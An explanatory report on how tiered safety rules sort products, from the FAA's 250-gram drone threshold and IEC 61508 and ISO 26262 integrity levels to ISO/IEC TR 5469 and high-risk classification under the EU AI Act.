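# Tiered requirements in AI safety standards and how definitions of covered systems set which rules apply

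## What is a tiered safety requirement, and what does a definition do in it?

A tiered safety requirement is a rule that places heavier duties on some products than on others, usually according to how much harm the rule-makers expect from each. A tier is one level of the rule and the requirements that apply at that level. Engineers have worked with such rules for decades in industrial control systems, medical devices and cars, and lawmakers and AI companies now sort AI in the same way. The definitions used to sort products into tiers determine who must test, document or report, and who can proceed without doing so. Rules for small drones are a good first example because each fits into a sentence or two, and almost anyone can use a kitchen scale to check whether their drone is over the weight limit.

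### Drones at 250 grams

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, requires owners to register their drones. According to the FAA's *How to Register Your Drone*, the only exemption is for drones that weigh less than 250 grams and are flown only for recreation. Owners of registered drones must put the registration number on the aircraft and comply with Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast its identity and position while it flies.

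Every tiered rule has four parts: a scope definition, a threshold, requirements and an exception. The scope definition determines which things the rule covers at all. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), which first set the dividing line for drones, covers unmanned aircraft under 55 pounds that people fly outdoors, so a drone flown only indoors is outside the rule whatever it weighs. The threshold is the value at which a thing passes from one tier to the next, here 250 grams. Each tier has its own requirement, which for the heavier drones means registration, the number on the aircraft and Remote ID. The exception releases a group that the rule would otherwise cover, in this case only recreational fliers of light drones. A wedding photographer who flies a 249-gram drone for pay still has to register it.

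DJI, the Chinese company behind the best-known consumer drones, has built drones to stay under this threshold since 2019. Its first Mavic Mini weighed 249 grams and the Japanese version 199. The Drone Girl (2019), a drone news site, noted that the low weight had a regulatory benefit as well as a safety benefit. DJI writes that when regulators called drones under 250 grams the safest, "we took that as a challenge".

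The Mini 5 Pro of 2025 is even closer to the limit. DroneDJ's *Does DJI Mini 5 Pro drone actually weigh under 250 grams?* (2025) quotes specifications that give its weight as 249.9 grams, plus or minus 4, so two drones of the same model can belong in different tiers. The larger battery would probably put the drone over the limit, since it added more than 40 grams on the previous model and the FAA counts weight at takeoff with everything on board. The FAA also gives the limit as both 0.55 pounds and 250 grams, but 0.55 pounds is about 249.5 grams, so a drone of exactly 249.9 grams is under the limit in grams and over it in pounds.

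In Europe, whether a drone's owner must register may depend on whether the drone has a camera or counts as a toy, rather than on its weight. *I bought a DJI Mini (weight 249g) how can I operate it?*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), tells the owner to register because the drone has a camera and is not a toy under the EU's toy directive. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Drone and Model Aircraft Code*, operators of drones between 100 and 250 grams must register if the drone has a camera and may choose whether to register if it does not.

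### Laws, standards and company frameworks

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish those who break it. A technical standard is a detailed specification that an expert body agrees on, such as how to run a test or which records to keep, but it is not binding by itself. An AI safety framework is a document that a developer writes, and can revise, to set out which abilities in its models would be dangerous and which safeguards it will then apply.

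The EU gives standards legal effect through its product laws. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, its legislators have confined these laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. They did the same in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act requires that people be able to "effectively" oversee certain systems but does not specify what effective oversight is. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose work industry largely leads, are to supply those details.

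Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, once the EU's Official Journal publishes the reference of a harmonised standard, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may comply in other ways, but following the standard is easier for them because, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the authorities then have to disprove conformity.

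The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. It had no legal effect until October, when the European Commission published its reference and the presumption of conformity began. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider that fully follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its data are sound and its system is accurate.

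Company frameworks began as promises companies made to themselves, but the law now uses them too. Developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, may show compliance through a Code of Practice. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission has confirmed as adequate. Providers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter have to write a Safety and Security Framework, which a regulator can read and query. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one part of that framework: who at the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance.

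### What goes on the scale: models, systems and components

With drones it is fairly clear what to weigh, but people who write AI rules have to choose which of several objects to assess. An AI model is a very large set of trained numbers, called parameters, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a working product built around one or more models, with an interface, filters, sources of data and usually a purpose. A component is a part inside a larger product, such as software in a lift that detects a person between the doors.

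One model can end up in thousands of systems, so it may matter before anyone knows what it will do. The commentary on Mondaq compares a high-risk system (the AI Act's class for sensitive uses and regulated products) to a supersonic aircraft, and the most powerful kind of model to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) also separates the two, classifying systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) note in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that a model with its own duties can go into a system that is also subject to the high-risk duties.

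For models, the nearest thing to a weight is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text, comparing the guess with what actually came next, and adjusting its parameters so that later guesses improve, over trillions of words. All of this is multiplication and addition, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), a floating-point number being a computer's version of a decimal. For an ordinary language model they estimate the total as

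training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat short of the 10^25 at which the EU's upper tier for models begins. FLOP is an amount, like kilometres driven; the confusingly similar FLOP/s is a speed.

Most of the AI Act's tiers do not depend on compute. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four tiers for AI systems, from banned practices down to minimal risk, and a system's tier depends largely on what people use it for. For AI inside products, the function of the AI component also matters. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices, toys and lifts among the products in which an AI safety component can trigger high-risk duties. Laws, standards and company frameworks together use at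 least seven criteria to assign tiers.

| Criterion | Question behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How bad is a failure? | The four safety integrity levels of IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety functions that Pouget and Zuhdi describe |
| Intended use | What is the system for? | Credit scoring, under the EU AI Act |
| Component function | What does the part do in the product? | An AI safety component in a lift |
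| Training compute | How much arithmetic went into training? | The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP |
| Developer revenue | How large is the company? | Extra duties for large developers in California's frontier-model law |
| Capability | What can the model do? | Help with making a biological weapon, in developers' frameworks |
| Autonomy | How far does it act without a person? | The scale of driving automation, from driver assistance to driverless cars |

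Unlike the other criteria, revenue describes the company and would stay the same if the model were harmless. It is a better guide to which companies can afford the paperwork than to what might go wrong.

### Two ways for a threshold to be wrong

Risk varies by degree, but a threshold sorts products into only two groups, so it will misclassify some of them. Let *x* be the quantity the regulator measures, *t* the threshold, *r* the true risk, and *r\** the risk at which the regulator would want the duties to apply. Over-inclusion means the rule covers a harmless product (*x* ≥ *t* but *r* < *r\**), and under-inclusion means it misses a dangerous one (*x* < *t* but *r* ≥ *r\**). Raising *t* exempts more harmless products but also more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the regulator needs an *x* that tracks *r* more closely.

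In practice *x* is nearly always a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the risk itself. The FAA knew that weight was a rough proxy. In 2015 it had a task force recommend which drones to exempt from registration. The task force considered speed, altitude, payload, cameras and autonomous flight before settling on mass. It compared the greatest energy a drone can reach in free fall from 500 feet with research on how much energy makes falling debris lethal. It then estimated how often drones fail and how likely a falling drone is to hit an unprotected person in a densely packed city. For drones of 250 grams or less, it estimated 4.7 × 10^-8 deaths on the ground per flight hour, or fewer than one per 20 million flight hours.

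The members left collisions with aircraft out of that calculation because nobody had the data, and those who represented manned aviation said that this worried them. The 250-gram line therefore doesn't account for damage to aircraft, and a drone too light to kill a pedestrian may still be heavy enough to wreck an engine.

The task force accepted a crude line so that owners could understand and apply it, which it believed would encourage them to comply. The FAA agreed that combining weight with other factors would be harder to implement and could confuse people. One member of the public had pointed out that speed, altitude and flight time change whenever an owner swaps the battery or the propeller, so a rule based on them would raise the question of a new registration with each swap. Compute appeals to AI regulators for a similar reason. A developer can estimate it before training starts,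 but can only find out what the model can do by testing it after training. Compute is still only one possible approximation of the risk, as Smith and colleagues stress.

People also reuse proxies for purposes that those who chose them did not intend. The task force asked the FAA not to reuse the 250-gram threshold for operating restrictions unless safety required it. According to DJI, other countries quickly adopted the figure for many of their drone rules anyway. The company argued in 2017 that drones up to 2.2 kilograms should count as lowest-risk. DJI sells drones, so it has a commercial interest in a higher threshold, but its complaint about reuse is fair.

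Britain, by contrast, lowered the weight at which drone fliers must take a theory test from 250 grams to 100 on 1 January 2026. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that the change could affect up to 500,000 people. The regulator wanted more people to know the safety rules; it was not responding to drones becoming more dangerous. Because the test is free and online, covering too many people does little harm, and a low threshold is easy to defend. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it triggered a year of safety testing.

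Designing a product to fall below a threshold can also make it safer. Mass contributes to the damage a drone does on impact, so when DJI cut its drone's weight to qualify for an exemption, it also made the drone less dangerous. If a threshold used a proxy that is only correlated with danger, a company could get below it without reducing the danger.

### Fixed rules and rebuttable presumptions

The 250-gram line is a fixed rule, so the owner of a 260-gram foam glider must register it even if they can prove that it would not hurt a pedestrian. A rebuttable presumption, by contrast, is a classification that holds unless the developer shows that it should not. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and to belong in the upper tier, but its provider may argue that it does not.

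Fixed rules are quick and easy to apply because nobody has to argue about risk, but their errors go uncorrected. A presumption lets someone correct errors by disputing it, and much then depends on who has to provide the evidence. The authorities have to provide it for harmonised standards, while the developer has to for the compute threshold, which seems reasonable because the developer knows its own model best.

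Rebuttal can only correct over-inclusion, however, because developers are unlikely to argue that their own models belong in a heavier tier. As Smith and colleagues describe, the AI Act separately allows the Commission to place a dangerous model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

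## How do established safety standards grade systems by hazard and design?

The FAA's task force converted an estimate of deaths per flight hour into a weight that owners could check at home. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants instead work directly with accident rates. They estimate how often an accident would happen without protection, decide how often they can tolerate one, and build protective equipment reliable enough to reduce the first rate to the second. This discipline is called functional safety, and its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission.

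### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades each safety function with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A safety function is an action that prevents a particular kind of accident, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. For functions that operate continuously or have to act more than once a year, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting people.

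| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 years |

For functions that act less often, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when needed. That probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for SIL 1, and each further level divides the range by ten. Suppose a tank with no safety valve would burst once in 20 years, and its operator will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. The engineers leave the valve out of the 20-year estimate because counting it would make the tank look safe already and let them justify a cheaper valve.

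A high level requires more than reliable parts. IEC 61508 also lists techniques for writing and checking software, and its recommendations get stronger as the level rises. It recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program at SIL 1 and 2, and highly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. Formal methods, in which engineers specify the software in mathematical notation so that they can prove things about it, are highly recommended only at SIL 4. The assessor must also be more independent at higher levels. Another person in the same department can assess a SIL 1 system, while SIL 4 requires a separate organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, the choice depends partly on how new and complicated the design is.

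The standard requires these techniques because the failure rates in the table cover only random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks or a capacitor that ages. Software does not wear out, and its bugs are systematic failures, which recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design. Nobody has a good way to count the bugs that remain in a program, so the standard requires stricter methods instead of a measured failure rate. Estimates of how many bugs each extra method removes rest largely on professional judgement.

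### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. It has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below them is a class called QM, for quality management, where a carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. To find the level, engineers describe a hazardous event and score it on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are probably fatal or that people may not survive.
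- Exposure runs from E1, a situation that hardly ever occurs, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, through C2, at least 90%, to C3, fewer than 90%.

If a power-steering motor turns the wheel by itself at motorway speed, the crash could kill people (S3), cars spend more than a tenth of their time at such speeds (E4), and most drivers could not hold the car in its lane (C3). The table in ISO 26262 assigns this combination ASIL D. Adding the three digits reproduces the whole table: a sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

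If the carmaker fits a weaker motor, which more than 90% of drivers could overpower, controllability changes from C3 to C2, the sum falls to 9 and the function drops to ASIL C. Fewer drivers would lose control, although the crash would be just as deadly for those who did.

The level first attaches to a safety goal, in this case that the motor must not steer against the driver. As *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains, every safety requirement that engineers derive from the goal inherits the level and its list of recommended methods. Applying these methods to a large piece of software at ASIL D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers split the requirement between two independent components, which is called decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original level.

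In the steering example, one processor could calculate how hard the motor should push. A second, with its own sensor and power supply, could cut the current whenever the motor pushes the wrong way. Each can be built to ASIL B because the accident now happens only if both fail. If each failed in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But if the processors shared a power supply, they would fail together whenever it did. The engineers therefore have to show that no single cause can disable both. The function as a whole must also still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

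The split into D and QM is attractive for AI in cars because a neural network could carry no safety level while a conventional monitor carries the full ASIL D. The split works if the monitor can recognise the danger by simple means. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a motor is applying too much force. But to check whether a shape on the road is a pedestrian, the monitor would need a perception system about as good as the one it monitors, and that system would probably be another neural network.

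DO-178C similarly sorts aircraft software into levels A to E by the worst effect of a failure, from catastrophic to none. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, many with independent verification, while no objectives apply to Level E.

### Why learned components do not fit

All these methods depend on someone being able to write down what the software should do. Engineers turn each hazard into requirements and each requirement into code and tests, then check the tests against the requirements. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers train a neural network on examples. The network's behaviour is in its parameters, so the usual measures of test coverage are not meaningful. A single photograph can execute nearly every line of the code that runs the network, but the developer would learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph.

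Ladkin (2024) writes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Engineers could evaluate such software statistically instead, he writes, but doing so is controversial for safety software.

He also gives an example of a systematic failure in a learned component. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her, but the software kept changing how it classified her in the last five seconds. Volvo, which built the car, had installed its own automatic braking, but this was switched off in favour of Uber's system, which braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. In this account no part had worn out, so the failure rates of the camera and the processor would not have helped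 predict the crash.

Such a failure still occurs at some rate, but the rate depends on the road as well as the network. If a network misclassifies people pushing bicycles, it will fail more often in Amsterdam than on a desert highway, even with the same parameters. A test result from one place is therefore weak evidence of how often the network will fail in another.

Confirming a low failure rate by testing also takes a very long time. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in *T* hours is e^(-λT). An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below λ therefore needs about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. For the upper limit of SIL 3, that is 30 million hours, or more than three years of non-stop driving by a fleet of 1,000 cars. The fleet may have to repeat the test whenever the developer retrains the network.

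The car industry has responded by adding standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers faults, while ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where nothing is broken but a sensor or a specification is not good enough for the conditions. ISO (2024) then added ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, which engineers are meant to use with the other two. It recommends deriving the AI's safety requirements from several sources, including a definition of the inputs the AI may receive and the shortcomings that appear in operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies this to a component that detects whether a self-driving car is still inside its permitted operating area.

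A newer project aims to set numerical targets for these requirements. Wang (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reports that Chinese and American experts will jointly lead an international standard on AI safety in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, says the key figure for automated driving is at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which engineers would then divide among the AI subsystems. That rate is ten times the highest that SIL 1 permits. The two figures may not count the same kind of failure, but they suggest that expectations for automated driving and industrial safety equipment are far apart.

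### Two scales in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Outside cars, the main document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, notes that the report's writers worked in liaison with the team responsible for IEC 61508. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report first acknowledges that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It then classifies AI on two scales, one for how engineers use it and one for how well existing safety methods work on it.

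The first scale has six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | Software that diagnoses a faulty sensor |
| B1 | A tool for developing a safety function that can make automated decisions | A program that generates shutdown logic |
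| B2 | A tool for developing a safety function that cannot make automated decisions | A program that suggests test cases for an alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A controller that changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A scheduling program in an isolated sandbox |

The second scale has three technology classes. AI is in Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards cover only part of what is needed but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. It is in Class III if no such methods exist. A linear formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand is in Class I, and so is a learned formula that engineers can fully analyse afterwards. Deep neural networks are more likely to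 be in Class II or III. One component can span several classes, since the ordinary software libraries a network runs on can be in Class I even when the network is not.

Together the two scales determine what a developer can do.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and add requirements suited to the usage level | No known methods reduce the risk enough |
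| Usage level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

The robot's hand detector is at A1 and, if it is a deep network, probably in Class II at best. Its developers would have to add to the usual methods, for example with extra checks on the training data or a conventional supervisor that keeps the arm within safe limits. For Class II, TR 5469 suggests working through three stages: acquiring the data, learning from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they need, then methods to achieve them, then criteria for accepting the result. These choices have to fit an overall standard of acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

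At Levels A1 to C, the AI also has to stop learning before it goes into use, because otherwise its behaviour would gradually move away from what engineers had tested. It may continue learning in use only at Level D.

Human supervision does not necessarily make a system safer. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who cannot see black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. This is a problem for the controllability score in ISO 26262, which assumes that a driver who intervenes makes the situation safer.

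For Class II, the table in TR 5469 lists only an "appropriate set of requirements" at every usage level from A1 to C, and readers must assemble that set from existing standards and a literature review. The usage levels also don't indicate how severe an accident would be. A detector that prevents bruises and one that prevents deaths are both at A1, and they differ only once engineers apply the SIL from IEC 61508.

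Ladkin objects that TR 5469 assumes an architecture in which the AI is an oracle that conventional software queries for predictions. That does not describe NASA's experimental NF-15B aircraft, in which a neural network modified the commands to the control surfaces and kept learning in flight. His objection seems weaker against the text that India adopted, which refers to a model and its parameters where he quotes "an algorithm and a model", and he concedes that a prediction is only one example of an output. But NASA's network would still be hard to reconcile with TR 5469, because it learned during use and was part of the control loop.

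### Grading a function and grading a technology

A SIL or an ASIL applies to a function. If closing a valve is a SIL 2 function, it remains one whether a spring, a relay or a neural network closes the valve. The EU AI Act's definition of a safety component also depends on what the part does in the product. By contrast, a technology class in TR 5469 depends on the technology and what is known about it. If researchers found a way to verify deep networks, a network could move from Class III to Class II without being changed.

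The two grades can therefore differ. A network that dims the lights in a warehouse may be impossible to analyse but still need no safety work if its failure can't hurt anyone. A network that decides when to shut down a reactor needs a great deal of evidence, and its developers may find that nobody knows how to produce it. A rule based only on the technology would require needless work on the warehouse system. If the rule considered only the function, the reactor's developers would have to produce that evidence even though nobody had checked whether they could.

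### The successor is still a draft

TR 5469 contains no requirements. Ladkin points out that a technical report is purely informative, although courts may still treat one as a guide to good practice. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as requirements that engineers will use alongside existing functional safety standards. The second part is guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third gives examples.

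ISO and IEC registered Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 as a new project in May 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore, a consultancy with a voting member in the working group, based a June 2026 webinar on a draft and warned that the content might still change. MassRobotics' *Understanding ISO/IEC TS 22440* advertises a two-day course, scheduled by Reynolds & Moore for October, that is based on the latest draft.

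One open question is how much to require of AI whose contribution to safety is too small to reach SIL 1. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, discussed it in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* when the working group was due to meet in Sydney. He reported that some people would regulate this bottom tier only lightly. He was wary of that because he had seen people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaved nicely. He wanted AI developers to manage their requirements, keep track of versions and prove that the concept works. These demands are modest compared with those of IEC 61508, and they seem a sensible minimum for a tier where many developers will be new to safety work.

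### What carries over to general-purpose models

The usage levels in TR 5469 apply fairly well to language models. Suppose a chemical plant uses one to summarise maintenance reports on an isolated computer. That use is Level D, where the model's class is irrelevant. If the model adjusts pump speeds while a separate shutdown system protects the tank, it is at Level C because it affects how often the shutdown system has to act. If it decides when to shut the plant down, it is at Level A1. A large language model is probably in Class III, for which TR 5469 offers no requirements at Level C or A1. The model that was acceptable for summarising reports would then have no known route to approval for either of the other two uses.

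Engineers can also reuse the idea of an independent safeguard. A mechanical limit on a pump works even if the language model controlling the pump behaves strangely. But this depends on a danger that someone can express as a physical quantity, such as pressure or speed. If the danger is that the model will help somebody make a weapon, there is no such quantity to limit. The safeguard may have to be another model that reads the conversation. Two models trained on similar text may well make the same mistake, and decomposition gives no credit for a second component that fails together with the first.

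The scoring method transfers badly to general-purpose models because they have no fixed function. A wrong answer about a drug dose, for example, would be hard to score by severity, exposure and controllability. It may go to a pharmacist who notices the error, a novelist who needs it for a plot, or a parent with a sick child. Each case would get a different score, and the developer doesn't know how common each will be. The developer of a self-driving car can restrict it to dry roads or to one city, but a chatbot's operating conditions are whatever people type. Some people will deliberately look for inputs that make the chatbot fail, so its developer can't estimate exposure the way a carmaker estimates how often a traffic situation occurs.

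Functional safety also uses a narrower definition of harm. TR 5469 takes its definition from IEC 61508, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. It does not cover discrimination, which the EU AI Act is partly meant to prevent.

Finally, there is no failure-rate data like that needed for the SIL table. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that the rate of unsafe actions in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, could serve as quantitative evidence for functional safety, but notes that the framework is not itself a functional safety standard. If an agent took 2 unsafe actions in 1,000 test tasks and carried out 10 similar tasks an hour at work, it would take an unsafe action about once every 50 hours. That rate is 2,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures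 that SIL 1 permits. The comparison is rough because many of those actions would do no harm. A more serious weakness is the assumption that the test tasks resemble the real ones, because nobody knows in advance what tasks a general-purpose model will be given.

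## When does an AI component make a product high-risk under EU law?

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system's tier depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or to be such a product itself. The second is to be intended by its provider for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants.

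*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the product route, including the definition of a safety component, in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply.

### The steps in Article 6

The Act classifies only AI systems as high-risk, and it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A lift controller that only follows rules a programmer wrote by hand would normally fall outside this definition, however dangerous its failure might be.

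The next step is to establish the system's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this depends on sales material, public statements and technical documentation as well as the manual. If advertisements show a chatbot ranking CVs, forbidding its use in hiring in the terms of service will not keep it out of the high-risk tier. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. On that reading, many general-purpose assistants would be high-risk unless their providers clearly restricted them.

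For the product route, Annex I lists the EU's product safety laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices, and Section B those on cars, aircraft, trains and ships. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, AI covered by these laws is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product. Since the Omnibus, this assessment counts only if it concerns health and safety, so a wireless device that needs one solely because its transmitter might disturb other radio signals no longer meets the second condition.

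Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice. A system must match a specific use listed within one of these areas. For example, a bank's program for scoring customers' creditworthiness matches a listed use, but a program for detecting financial fraud does not. A system may still be high-risk even if a person signs off on the result. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, the classification of a hiring tool depends mainly on how much it actually influences the decision.

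High-risk status brings the duties in Articles 8 to 27, which National Law Review describes as the strictest in the Act. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, run a quality management system, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most listed uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have their own duties.

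### What counts as a safety component

The definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) has always contained two alternative tests. A component qualifies if it fulfils "a safety function" for the product or AI system it belongs to, or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes.

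The 2024 text did not define a safety function. In recital 7 of the Omnibus, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, the legislators write that the 2024 wording left providers unable to tell whether their systems qualified. They were concerned that it could extend the high-risk tier beyond what the risks justified, so they added a definition. Under it, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

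Under the new Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it serves solely non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. The new Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recital, AI does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

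Two components in a lift show what changed. The first is a camera with an image-recognition network that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. Under the 2024 wording, it met both tests for a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and the doors could hurt someone if it failed. It still meets both today, and because lifts need a third-party assessment, it is high-risk under either version.

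The second component is a program that monitors the motor's vibrations and predicts when the lift will need a technician, to reduce downtime. Under the 2024 wording, a cautious lawyer could have called this a safety function, since maintenance makes a lift safer and the Act did not specify how directly a component had to contribute to safety. Under the new wording, the program's purpose is service efficiency. If the brakes and regular inspections do not depend on it, a wrong prediction can leave people without a working lift but does not endanger them, so the program changes from arguably high-risk to not high-risk.

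The same program could become a safety component again, without any change to its code, if the provider sold it as a replacement for regular inspections. If it then missed a worn cable, nobody else might notice in time, so its failure would endanger passengers. This could be true even if the sales brochure described the program as a way to save money.

The definition of a safety component does not settle whether other safeguards count when judging if a component's failure would endanger people. Engineers who set a safety integrity level leave protective equipment out of their first estimate of the risk. If a provider did the same and ignored a lift's emergency brake, a program that adjusts the motor's speed to save energy could easily be a safety component. If the provider counted the brake, the program might fall outside the definition. The classification of many optimisation programs depends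 on which approach is right.

The rules also seem to leave a gap for property. Article 3(14) defines safety components to include those that could endanger property, but paragraph 1b refers only to health and safety. A program that solely improves the efficiency of a gas boiler, and could ruin the boiler without hurting anyone, would be a safety component under that definition. Paragraph 1a then appears to exclude it, and paragraph 1b doesn't reverse the exclusion.

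According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft guidelines' examples of safety components include collision detection, gas monitoring and lane assistance, while AI that plays music in a toy or forecasts crop yields does not count as one. Arthur Cox adds that only the AI Act's definition matters for this classification, so a manufacturer can't rely on a different definition of "safety component" in the law that covers its product.

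### The exception in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still avoid high-risk status if the system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One way to show this is that it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. There is no such exception on the product route. The system also has to meet at least one of four conditions:

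- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by department.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a written staff appraisal.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher's grades have become unusually harsh.
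- It prepares material for an assessment, for instance by translating foreign diplomas before an admissions officer reads them.

The exception never applies to a system listed in Annex III that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, financial situation, reliability or behaviour. A program that scores applicants from their CVs does this, so it is high-risk even if its provider describes the score as preparation for an interview. The exception is therefore most useful for tools that handle documents. The profiling rule applies only within Annex III, so a film service that profiles its viewers to recommend films does not become high-risk.

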